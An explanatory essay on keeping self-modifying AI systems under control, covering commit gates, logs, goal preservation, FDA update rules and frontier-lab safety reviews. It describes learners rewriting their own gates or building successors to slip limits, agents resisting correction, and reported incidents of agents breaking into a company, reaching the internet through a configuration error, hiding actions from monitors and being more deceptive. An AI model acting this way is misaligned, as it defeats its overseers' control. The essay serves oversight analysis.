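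A fault can also spread from one kind of state to another. Tallam divides an agent into five layers: its original training, the later training that shapes its default behaviour, its written self-description, its memory, and any changes it makes to its weights while in use. The self-description affects what the agent notices and stores in memory, and its memories may later become training data. Reverting the description leaves those effects in place, and more of them build up the longer the owner waits. Tallam calls this the ratchet problem.

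To test the idea, Tallam gave a language model agent a self-description that called for careful answers, then replaced it with one that called for short, decisive answers. Simulated users asked for speed, and the agent could store what they said. Tallam then restored the first description but kept the memories. A second model rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly the agent's answers to five workplace problems showed the decisive style.

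| Self-description | Memories | Decisive style |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | None | 2.0 |
| Decisive | None | 7.0 |
| Decisive | Kept | 7.0 |
| Careful again | Kept | 5.4 |

The share of the shift that survived the rollback was

$$\frac{5.4-2.0}{7.0-2.0}=0.68.$$

Tallam presents the result as preliminary because it comes from five tasks and one family of models. More seriously, the experiment has no run in which the agent had the same conversations under the careful description. Users asked the agent to remember that speed mattered more than completeness, so a careful agent might have stored the same requests and also scored 5.4. The experiment therefore shows that memories can override a self-description, but not that the edited description caused those memories.

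Deleting the memories as well would have returned the agent to its starting state, which scored 2.0, but it would have erased everything the agent had learned about its users. If the agent had also trained on the memories, the owner would have needed the old weights too for a full rollback.

### Logs that can replay and branch

A detailed log can help the owner find what a bad change affected. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a system that records rule changes, tool calls, model responses and results in a permanent list of events. Most events link to the event that caused them. The software works out the agent's current state by reading the list from the beginning. Because the list contains the model's past answers, the software can replay a run exactly without calling the model again.

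An owner can also fork a run, which means copying its history up to a chosen event and continuing differently from there. To change one setting at step 150 of a 200-step run, she needs to run only the steps from 150 onwards. She could use a fork to try a candidate before committing it. After a bad commit, she could fork the run just before the mistake and see which later writes turn out differently.

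The second use is limited because the logged answers no longer apply once a changed instruction alters what the model receives, so the software has to call the model again. The office assistant's customers would also have replied differently to different emails, and the log doesn't contain those replies. A fork can show what the assistant might have become without the bad instruction, but it can't recover that version exactly.

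Nakajima hasn't tested ActiveGraph on a self-improving agent or measured whether it helps agents do their tasks better. The demonstration is a 671-event investment-research run that uses recorded answers from models and tools. A tool that changes the outside world still does so the first time it runs. The software also has to replay the whole log each time and can't yet shorten it, which would be a burden for an agent that runs for years.

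### Why wait before a permanent change?

The best argument for a second step comes from the economics of land use. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974) study choices that can't be reversed, such as building on wilderness. If people will learn more about the consequences later, leaving the land alone has extra value because they can still build on it then. Economists call this quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

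Suppose a permanent change to a learner gains 10 with probability 0.8 and loses 30 with probability 0.2. Committing now is worth, on average,

$$0.8\times10-0.2\times30=2.$$

If the owner first pays 1 for a test that always gives the right answer, she commits only when the change is good. Waiting is then worth

$$0.8\times10+0.2\times0-1=7.$$

If the test reveals nothing, she faces the same choice as before and has paid 1 for the delay, so waiting is worth $2-1=1$.

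She doesn't need to know the exact probability of harm, because with these gains and losses, waiting for the perfect test is better than committing now whenever that probability is above one in thirty. With the original probabilities, even an imperfect test that lowers her payoff by 1 is worth running if it judges both good and bad changes correctly more than about 64% of the time.

Delay helps only if it brings information that could change the decision. In this example, a week's pause in which nobody examines the candidate is worth 1, and so is approval by a reviewer who accepts everything. Repeating a test on the same saved cases may add very little information, which is one reason to confirm a candidate on new evidence.

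Some information arrives only after the change is in use. As Fisher and Hanemann point out in *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), Arrow and Fisher's 1974 argument assumed that people would learn about the consequences whether or not they built on the land. An owner who wants to know how customers will react to a new style of email may learn nothing by waiting. She could try it on a few customers first to find out while limiting the possible loss.

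The argument is also weaker for changes that are easy to reverse. If the owner could spot the bad change quickly and undo it after losing only 2, committing now would be worth $0.8\times10-0.2\times2=7.6$, more than the 7 from waiting. It makes sense to let the assistant try a new layout for its private notes straight away, but to test a new payment rule first.

### When waiting is permanent too

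Postponing or refusing a change can also do permanent damage. The OECD notes that both the benefits at stake and the costs of a policy may be irreversible. Suppose the assistant has been copying confidential files to the wrong address, and the candidate change fixes the fault. More files are exposed each day the change is tested, and committing it later cannot undo that exposure.

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the rule that a decision maker should commit only when the cost of deferring exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. In the example above, perfect information is worth 6 because it raises the value of the decision from 2 to 8. If the cost of the test and the harm done during the delay add up to more than 6, the owner should commit now. The same reasoning applies if the opportunity might disappear. If the test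 costs 1, waiting is better unless the chance of losing the opportunity is above 62.5%.

Refusing a candidate change is often easy to reverse, because the owner can save the candidate and test it again later. Saving it doesn't help if the benefit depended on acting at a particular time, or if the learner didn't store an observation that it will never see again. A saved candidate may also stop working as the rest of the system changes.

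A commit rule that always keeps the incumbent during testing makes sense only if the incumbent is the safe choice, which it isn't in the case of the leaking files. As a third option, the owner can stop the assistant from sending any files while she tests the fix. She loses some useful work, but she can lift the restriction whenever she likes.

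## Who enforces the limits, and would the learner keep them?

Something outside the learner has to enforce the limits, because a learner that can rewrite its own gate can also remove it. A capable learner might limit changes to itself because a changed version might not pursue its present goals, but that doesn't give it a reason to keep to a budget that its owner set. Limits on self-modification also don't automatically cover a new system that the learner builds.

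### A gate for the gate

Suppose the office assistant may edit the program that compares its old and new instruction files. If it lowers the passing score, every later edit will pass more easily. The owner could add a second program to check edits to the first, but the second would need protection too, and so on.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) turns this regress into a formal result about programs that can rewrite their own source code. For any safety rule written in the source, some workable series of edits rewrites it. An evaluator that vetoes such edits doesn't help, because it is also in the source and an edit can replace it. A rule is unconditionally safe only if it is enforced by something the program can't write to, such as separate software, hardware or an institution. The result shows that a harmful series of edits exists, but it doesn't show that a learner is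 likely to follow it.

### Keeping the gate out of reach

The simplest way to enforce the limits is to store the gate where the learner can't write. The *Infinity Machine* (2026), a research agent that edits its own control software, has a fixed core called the kernel that grades proposed versions. These versions run in fresh, isolated environments that never contain the kernel's code, the hidden test data, the scoring programs or any passwords. If an edit changes even one byte of a kernel file, the kernel rejects it before grading. The kernel also holds changes that bring suspiciously large gains for review.

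*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes agents that may rewrite their methods for proving theorems, while a fixed copy of the proof-checking program Lean checks whether each proof is correct. This case is unusually favourable because Lean can check every step of a proof, whereas no such program exists for checking whether an email was helpful.

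*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a survey, adds permissions and logs to what the changeable part of an agent must never control, alongside its own grading. It also bars an edited version from having wider access to files or networks than the version it came from. Without this second rule, a learner could pass every test honestly and still gain wider access with each commit.

Keeping the gate out of the learner's reach works only if the boundary holds and the gate's checks are correct. In the Infinity Machine, two scoring programs written by the operator remained exploitable for a full round of improvement before anyone fixed them. Tests before a commit are also less useful if the learner behaves differently when tested.

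If nobody can change a commit gate, nobody can fix its errors. *OpenComputer* (2026), a project that builds both software tasks for AI agents and the programs that check the results, gives an example from a photo-tagging task. The agent completed the task, but the checker looked for the tags in the wrong database and marked four of the ten requirements as failed. After a revision to the checker, all ten passed. The revision process could change the checker and its documentation, but not the record of the agent's work, the task or the expected result. This program checked a task rather than a self-modification, but the same fault in a commit gate would block good candidates until someone repaired it.

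The owner therefore needs a safe way to change the gate herself. Wu and colleagues require a separate argument that the new gate is valid, and the record of the error budget must carry over. A certificate issued under the old rule doesn't authorise a change to the rule. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) suggests giving the old and new gates the same frozen candidates and comparing their decisions with a protected reference. Suppose the owner has since thoroughly tested 50 old candidates. The gates' decisions differ on six, and the new gate's decision is correct for five of those. This is only weak evidence for the new gate, since a fair coin gives five or more heads in six tosses about 11% of the time.

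### Changes that can't name the gate

Soni restricts the language in which the learner proposes changes. In the policy-editing part of Antahkarana, the language can express changes to policy rules but has no terms for the evaluation process, the safeguards on thresholds or the verifier. No valid proposal can describe a change to these components, so the system doesn't have to recognise and refuse such changes.

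This protection assumes that proposals are the learner's only way to change anything, and that the program that reads them does only what the language allows. The learner must not be able to rewrite that program, so a restricted language still needs an enforcement layer outside the learner. A restricted language works better for settings and lists than for instructions in ordinary English, which can describe almost anything.

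A narrow language can express few improvements. When Soni later let the system improve its abilities too, the system needed a stronger gate with five new rules. A checker confirmed that these rules held for all 72 possible inputs to a simplified model of the gate, but the model again left out the system's learned parts.

### Limits that every new gate must keep

A learner could also be allowed to edit the gate that approves its edits, as long as every new gate enforces the same limit. Wang and colleagues treat the gate as another part of the learner that it can change. Editing the gate affects learnability only by changing which predictors the learner can reach. Their capacity condition therefore applies to everything the learner could reach under any gate it might adopt.

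The learner can keep such a limit through many changes of gate by induction. The first gate enforces the limit and accepts a replacement only if the replacement also enforces the limit and applies the same acceptance rule to its own replacements. Every later gate then enforces the limit too.

The argument assumes that the first gate is correct, that the limit is defined exactly, and that no check ever fails. A limit such as "about as strict as the previous gate" can drift with each replacement, unlike a fixed one such as "at most twenty lines from the January version". If each replacement has an independent 1% chance of losing the limit, the chance that it survives 100 replacements is about 37%. A bad edit to the gate can remove the protection against every later mistake, whereas an ordinary false commit leaves the gate in place to check the next edit.

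Requiring proofs instead of tests would avoid this accumulation of errors, but a gate that relies on proofs can't establish that a new gate with the same axioms will never prove something false. This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. The gate could still prove narrower facts, such as that the new gate enforces the twenty-line limit. An owner who needs only the learner to improve, not the gate, has little reason to take these risks.

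### Would an agent protect its own goals?

An agent might also limit its own changes without anyone forcing it to. Omohundro (2008) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems will tend to improve themselves and to preserve their goals, unless their designers counteract these tendencies. They would preserve their goals because a goal is more likely to be achieved if future versions of the system still pursue it.

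These two tendencies affect a write budget differently. If an assistant's goal is to answer as many emails as possible, it has a reason to keep that goal, but also a reason to remove a budget that slows it down. It has a reason to keep the budget only if the budget serves the goal or is part of it.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, work out when agents preserve their goals. In one example, a chess-playing agent discovers it can replace its goal with one that every outcome fully satisfies. Suppose it now wins 60% of its games but would win only 10% after the change, because it would no longer have a reason to play well. Three kinds of agent would value the options differently.

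| Agent | How it judges the future | Value per game if it keeps its goal | Value per game if it replaces its goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever goal it will have at the time | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, assuming that its play won't change | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Realistic | By its present goal, allowing for the change in its play | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its goal. The ignorant agent sees no difference and may do so by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse. Its value for an action $a$ after a history $h$ is

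$$Q_t(h,a)=\mathbb E\left[u_t+\gamma V_t^{\pi'}\right],$$

where $u_t$ is its present utility function, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\pi'$ is the policy that the action leaves in charge. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the original goal, in every situation that the agent actually reaches.

An earlier paper by Bill Hibbard, *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), reached a similar conclusion for an agent that modifies itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues showed that the agent doesn't need this rule, because its changes do no harm as judged by its original goal even if it chooses arbitrarily between equally good options.

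The proof assumes that the agent optimises perfectly, foresees the effects of its changes and judges them by its present goal. Tětek and colleagues showed that small errors in optimisation can remove the protection over time. The theorem covers only changes to the agent itself, so it doesn't rule out the agent interfering with the information it uses to judge success. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent built to maximise utility at each moment, as in reinforcement learning, has an incentive to change its goal.

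Where goal preservation works, it can make the agent harder to correct. If the designers gave it a slightly wrong goal, the agent has the same reason to resist their correction as to refuse a harmful self-edit. An agent meant to learn its goal gradually from people may modify itself so that it stops learning. The designers could instead make the goal penalise all self-modification, but this would also discourage useful changes, such as making the agent faster without altering its behaviour.

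### Would a capable AI avoid improving itself?

The usual argument about AI risk is that humans have reason to worry about a more capable AI whose goals may conflict with theirs. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI has the same reason to worry about creating a more capable version of itself.

An AI may conflict with an improved copy of itself even if it copies its goal exactly. Suppose an AI gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself. An improved copy would get credit only for its own clips, so the two would compete for metal. Giving both a shared score wouldn't guarantee agreement either, because training can teach a system to value something that merely accompanies the intended goal. The first AI may have come to value bending metal into clips, while its successor finds casting more efficient and comes to value casting.

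Salib cites an experiment in which an AI learned to open chests in a setting where keys were scarce. Researchers then put it in a setting with twice as many keys as chests. It still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

Whether an AI would act on this worry depends on the order in which it learns to recognise the risk, improve itself, and align the improved version with its own goals. Salib expects the abilities to appear in that order, because each of the later two seems to require most of the one before it and more. Most people can understand the risk, a few can improve AI, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI of roughly human ability would therefore pause its self-improvement until it had solved alignment. If alignment were easier than self-improvement, the AI would have no reason to pause, but Salib replies that humans would then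 probably solve alignment soon as well.

Salib's argument applies to systems that pursue goals and understand that they have them. It excludes tool-like systems without a model of their own goals, which may rule out many of today's self-modifying agents. The agents in Tayebati and colleagues' experiment proposed rules for themselves as part of the procedure, so their proposals are weak evidence of what a goal-directed system would choose.

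The size of the change matters too. Salib accepts that moving the same program to faster hardware would be less risky than retraining it. A one-line edit that the agent can easily undo seems even less risky, so an agent might refuse large changes but make many small ones.

Uncertainty about the successor's goals is not always enough to deter an agent either. Suppose an AI expects to achieve 40% of its goal as it is. An improved version would achieve 90% if it shared the goal and nothing if it didn't. On average, the AI does better by improving itself whenever the chance of a shared goal is above 44%. It has even less to lose if it expects its developers to replace it soon anyway.

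Competition could also override individual caution. Salib suggests that AIs might cooperate better than humans, for example by letting one another inspect their code, and that only a few could improve themselves at first. But humans might keep building more capable systems anyway.

Even if Salib is right, this kind of restraint protects the AI's goals, whatever they are. It ends once the AI can align its successor with itself, whether or not the AI is aligned with people, so an owner can't treat it as a substitute for a gate.

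Developers could try to directly train an AI to be reluctant to change. *Anti-Foom Anti-Doom*, an online essay about preventing AI from rapidly becoming superhuman, proposes teaching AIs to value their particular weights and hardware. Its author admits that this could encourage an AI to seek power, and that an AI which tolerates small changes might make them repeatedly. Unless changes are measured from a fixed reference point, a dislike of large changes has the same weakness as a nightly limit, because small changes can add up.

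### Is there a workable middle?

Sceptics doubt that anyone can write a good protocol for self-modification in advance, because a lax one lets harmful changes through and a strict one blocks useful ones. In experiments, ZayxShawn's lenient gate often approved worthless changes, while Cai and colleagues' cautious gate rejected nearly every candidate, including many that appeared to meet its target.

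One alternative is to rely on the learner's own judgement. A capable system that understood how its parts worked together might test a risky change on a copy of itself first. But it might not know how much theory it needs to judge such a change. An edit that seems to affect one habit could also remove the system's tendency to notice and repair the damage. A series of such changes could then end badly even though each one looked worthwhile.

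Better evidence can reduce both errors, allowing harmful changes and blocking useful ones, and only permanent changes need the most demanding tests. The choice between lax and strict rules is therefore less stark than the sceptics suggest. Trying a change on a copy is a form of two-step commit, so the disagreement is about whether the learner's own judgement is enough to confirm the change.

### Building a successor instead

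The more serious objection is that a learner could stay within its write budget and still build a more capable system. If it trains a separate model, its own weights and instructions don't change, and its distance from the anchor is zero.

*Anti-Foom Anti-Doom* suggests that building a successor may be easier than self-improvement, because the new system can have a completely different design. The successor's goals are also more likely to differ from the original's. Storing a model's weights in memory that can't be rewritten would reduce its weight budget to zero but wouldn't prevent it from designing another model. A commenter on the essay objects that companies wouldn't accept such memory because they need to update their models often, for instance to reverse the update that made GPT-4o too eager to please.

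The line between changing oneself and building something else may not be clear. Tětek and colleagues count influencing the development of a future AI as indirect self-modification. They also note that there may be no definite boundary between an agent and the world it acts on when the agent is part of that world.

The arguments about motive apply to successors better than write budgets do. Salib argues that an AI should neither become nor create a more capable system that doesn't share its goals. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent would also judge a new system by its own current goals, although their theorem covers only changes to the agent itself. But an AI with either motive could still create a successor that served the AI's goals at the owner's expense.

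One reply is to count every new system as a write by the learner that created it. The new system would have to pass the gate and could have no wider access than its creator. Soni's runtime applies several such controls. Each sub-agent works within signed permissions that it can't widen, and a supervisor can pause, isolate or shut it down. In Soni's tests, no sub-agent acted after such an order. Skills, memories and weight additions that the system produces can't leave its boundary without signed permission, and can't go to an outside company at all. These controls apply only to systems inside the runtime.

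A limit on computation avoids the question of what counts as the same system. The *Infinity Machine* stops an agent at its next model call once a run reaches its cost limit, and it starts no new proposing agents once a separate budget for the whole session is used up. A similar cap could prevent a system from training a large successor. By a common rule of thumb, training a model with $N$ weights on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations. Training seven billion weights on a trillion tokens would therefore take about $4\times10^{22}$ operations, which a cap of $10^{21}$ would rule out.

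The same cap would easily allow the learner to fine-tune an existing model of that size on ten million tokens, which takes about $4\times10^{17}$ operations. Even a small amount of fine-tuning can damage a model's safeguards, so a cap on computing can't replace the gate. The cap also works only on machines that the owner controls, and it doesn't stop other people from building a more capable system.

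## How do regulators and AI developers use such rules?

Medical regulators let a manufacturer describe future changes to its software and the tests those changes must pass, and then make the changes without a new review. The companies that build the most advanced AI models mostly write their own rules. OpenAI's latest rules require senior staff to approve a large training run before it continues. Both kinds of rules slow improvement, and a developer that adopts strict rules when its rivals don't may fall behind them.

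### How approved updates can make a device worse

For years the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved only "locked" medical algorithms, which don't change after approval, and reviewed updates separately. In 2019 it proposed that a manufacturer could agree on an update procedure with the agency in advance and then follow it without asking again. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019; published in *Biometrics* in 2021) studied what such automatic procedures might let through.

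One example from Feng and colleagues is ContaCT, a program that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans. It detected 87% of blockages (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 89% of the scans without one (its specificity). An update may raise one figure and slightly lower the other, so a gate that never allowed either to fall would block some useful changes. Feng and colleagues therefore call an update acceptable if neither figure falls by more than a set margin and at least one rises. With a five-point margin, an update that moved ContaCT to 84% sensitivity and 90% specificity would be acceptable.

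A series of updates that each pass this test can produce a much worse program. Suppose each update lowers one figure by 2.5 points and raises the other by 1.25, and the figure that falls alternates. Each update is acceptable compared with the version before it, but every two updates lower both figures by 1.25 points. After eight updates, ContaCT would be down to 82% and 84%.

Drug researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep. It can happen when each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last one approved. A software manufacturer could cause it unintentionally, for example by making its program cheaper or simpler a little at a time. Some manufacturers also have a reason to make changes that don't help patients, because competitors find it hard to compare their products with one that keeps changing.

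Feng and colleagues simulated several approval policies, running each 50 times. The table shows the device's sensitivity at the end of the run for the first two simulations and its average over the run for the last.

| What an update is compared with | Steady decline (final) | Ups and downs (final) | Growing data (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, every update passes | – | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| The original version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
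| The current version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Every version approved so far | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |

In the "steady decline" simulation, the manufacturer's updates followed the alternating pattern described above. The gate that compared each update only with the current version let sensitivity fall by about seven points. Using the original version as the anchor for comparison prevented most of the decline.

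But the anchor did badly when the proposals improved for fifteen rounds and then alternately got worse and better. Because a fixed anchor protects only the original standard, an update could then throw away most of the device's gains and still pass. The gate that compared each update with every approved version did well in both simulations because it protected later gains too.

That strict gate slowed improvement when most updates were good. In the "growing data" simulation, the manufacturer kept retraining the same kind of model on more patients. All the policies that allowed updates ended within a point of one another, but accepting every update reached that level sooner. Under the strict gate, sensitivity averaged almost ten points lower over the run, and patients treated early would have been the ones affected.

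### How the power to approve runs down

The strict gate also has an error budget, which allows an average of at most 0.2 bad approvals in a window of fifteen rounds. Each new test uses part of the budget, and that part becomes available again when the test drops out of the window. With an infinite window, the budget would never be restored, and eventually the gate could approve almost nothing, which statisticians call "alpha-death". A short window avoids this but gives up the limit on lifetime risk. Over 200 rounds, the rule allows about 2.5 bad approvals on average.

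Another of the policies lets a manufacturer earn more of the budget by making real progress. It looks for new benchmarks, meaning approved versions that are shown to be better than the previous benchmark. Within each window, it requires

$$\frac{\mathbb E[\text{bad approvals}]}{\mathbb E[1+\text{new benchmarks}]}\leq 0.2.$$

If the manufacturer can expect four new benchmarks, for example, the policy tolerates an average of one bad approval instead of 0.2. It leaves ordinary approvals out of the denominator because a manufacturer could get any number of them by switching back and forth between two equally good versions. When improvement was slow, the policy gained little extra tolerance for bad approvals and behaved much like the strict gate.

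Feng and colleagues conclude that neither policy can control errors indefinitely without losing much of the improvement, which fits the theoretical limits on repeated approval. They suggest that human experts do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

Their guarantees also assume that the patient population stays much the same. In one simulation, the old and new versions did well at different times, and the strict gate approved updates that looked better only for a while. Average sensitivity was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% without updates. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) presents approval rules for data that change over time.

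### Changes authorised in advance

The FDA's present scheme is narrower than the one in the simulations, which let manufacturers propose any change. Under a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer names the changes it intends to make. The FDA authorises these changes as part of the first marketing application, so they don't need a new one later (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device*, 2024). The law firm calls the December 4, 2024 guidance final, but National Law Review dates the final version to August 18, 2025. Baumhardt's *Small Change* (2025) says the most noteworthy difference between the draft and the December text was the title, which was broadened from machine learning to all AI-enabled software.

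According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan has three parts: the planned changes, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. For example, a manufacturer might plan to retrain a scan-reading program on images from more hospitals. The plan would specify which data the manufacturer will use, how it will test the new version and what scores that version must reach. Under the plan, the manufacturer can release the new version only if it reaches those scores.

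A significant change outside the plan still needs a new submission. For example, teaching the program to look for tumours as well as blocked arteries would change what the device is for. Changing the plan generally needs a new submission too, so a manufacturer can't loosen its own criteria for accepting updates without review.

The scheme also has some protection against bio-creep. The impact assessment compares the modified device with the unmodified one and considers the combined effect of all the planned changes. Under the 2022 law behind these plans, a manufacturer seeking clearance for a new device based on its similarity to an existing one must compare it with the version the FDA originally authorised, not a version later changed under a plan. These rules provide a fixed baseline, but they don't set an error budget for a long series of updates.

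The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has a similar exception. A high-risk system, such as one that diagnoses patients or screens job applicants, needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn after release doesn't count as substantial if the provider had already determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

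The FDA and the AI Act differ mainly in who examines the plan. The FDA reviews it before the product goes on sale. Under the AI Act, an outside body assesses high-risk medical software, but for many other high-risk uses, including hiring, the provider does the assessment itself. In those cases, a company could write its own list of permitted changes and be the only one to check it before release.

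### From compute intervals to safety reviews

Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, set their own checkpoints, and the early ones were based on computing power. According to the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's first safety framework, from 2023, required tests for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective training compute doubled. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. Anthropic's policy of the same year used a fourfold increase. A sixteenfold increase would therefore require four rounds of tests under OpenAI's rule and two under Anthropic's.

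*A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argued that the shorter interval might be wiser. Models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt had emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute, so a dangerous ability could conceivably emerge over a threefold increase and go unnoticed between Anthropic's tests. Like the office assistant's nightly limit, these intervals in effect capped growth between tests but not total growth.

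Newer rules depend more on dates and stages of development. In version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months and gives its leaders and board chances to veto big advances in capability. The commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls the policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, since Anthropic can change it at any time. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under EU rules to reconsider the safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months and to revise them if further training changes a model's abilities.

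OpenAI also reviews models before giving more people access to them. In September 2026, Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) described an alignment test that GPT-6 Astra had to pass before more of the company's staff could use it. By November, OpenAI required one safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

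### Approving a training run

Two incidents led OpenAI to add a check before training as well. In July 2026 its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. On September 28 it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that no frontier reinforcement-learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. Ideally this would be a "safety case", a structured, evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet make safety cases for AI as rigorous as the ones in those fields.

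In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing) describes OpenAI's procedure for approving a training run. The safety case must cover the training, the barriers that contain the model and the monitoring of its actions. Someone outside the group that wrote it then looks for holes in the argument, estimates the risk separately and writes a dissent, to which the training team must respond. Finally, the case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

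Individual vetoes make it harder for a dangerous run to get through, but they also block more safe ones. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 30% chance of missing a fatal flaw and a 10% chance of wrongly vetoing a safe run. If they judge independently, all three will miss the flaw only 2.7% of the time, but they will block 27% of safe runs. In practice they read the same documents and work for the same company, so they are likely to miss the same things. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a commentary on the guidelines, suggests also giving vetoes to board members and technical staff, so that one level of management doesn't hold them all.

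OpenAI resumed frontier training on October 1 after a pause. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. On October 16, three US agencies published voluntary guidance with a similar approval step. The guidance advises developers to start or resume a run only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

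In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) whose work is meant to complement the safety cases. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

### Limits on the developer and limits on the learner

A rule about training runs limits what an organisation may do. The training process is approved before anyone knows what model it will produce, and it may then change the weights thousands of times before the next approval. A two-step commit rule, however, requires a test of a finished, frozen candidate. A developer needs both, because a well-contained run can still produce a bad model. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement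 learning, not the use of the model afterwards.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra was much closer to a commit rule. OpenAI cancelled the model's release after internal tests showed that it was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra, the version already in use, and more inclined to act without the user's permission. A commit rule should lead to this sort of result, though OpenAI relied on its own judgement rather than a fixed statistical test.

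Some of OpenAI's proposals restrict the learner directly. For example, storing records of agents' actions in a form that nobody can overwrite prevents an agent from erasing evidence of what it did. Such protections can have gaps. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

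The developer's own rules are weak in a different way, because the developer can rewrite them without first persuading a regulator, as a device manufacturer has to persuade the FDA. OpenAI was already rewriting its safety framework in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). New evidence may justify a change like that, but a company under commercial pressure could also relax its rules this way.

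### Delay, missed improvements and security fixes

OpenAI admits that its new requirements slow its releases. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that stricter security imposed significant costs and delays on frontier research, and that monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models. A pause can also delay work that would make the models safer. When OpenAI moved its research to more secure systems that summer, it prioritized safety and alignment projects so they could restart sooner.

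Requiring approval before training may slow a developer much more than requiring it before release. If a finished model waits three weeks for release while work on the next one continues, each model comes out three weeks late, but the developer can still release as many of them. If every training run has to wait three weeks before it can continue, and no other useful work fills the time, the delays add up. A developer that would have finished a model every eight weeks would finish one every eleven, producing fewer than five a year instead of six or seven.

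Delaying a change can be dangerous when it is a security fix. While testing its defences, OpenAI found that attackers could exploit a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Brotli's developers had corrected the flaw in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they hadn't released a new version, so systems that relied on the released version remained exposed for months.

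A gate can have a faster route for urgent fixes. The FDA, for example, doesn't usually require a new submission for an update made only to strengthen a device's cybersecurity. The exception has to be narrow, or a manufacturer could call any change a security fix. A developer could also require a full test soon after an urgent fix takes effect, as long as the old version can still be restored.

### When one developer binds itself alone

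The FDA's rules apply to everyone who sells medical devices in the United States, so a manufacturer that follows them doesn't fall behind domestic rivals that ignore them. An AI developer that follows voluntary rules has no such protection. If it pauses for a month and its competitors don't, they may take its customers. The most capable model may also end up with a company that takes fewer precautions, in which case the pause could make the world less safe.

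InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. OpenAI therefore proposes shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Before a model crossed one of these limits, its developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The limits could rise as safety methods improved.

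The objection is a good reason to want common rules, but a weaker reason for a developer not to bind itself until those rules exist. OpenAI hasn't shown that it lost much from an 11-day pause, and it has an interest in emphasizing the loss. Anthropic also slowed down, delaying the initial training of its new advanced models by six weeks. A developer would lose more if it paused for many months or was already behind.

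Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, calls for mandatory national requirements that apply only to the few laboratories building the most capable systems. Because a national law would not cover foreign developers, Lehane also wants compatible international standards, including on when development should slow or stop.

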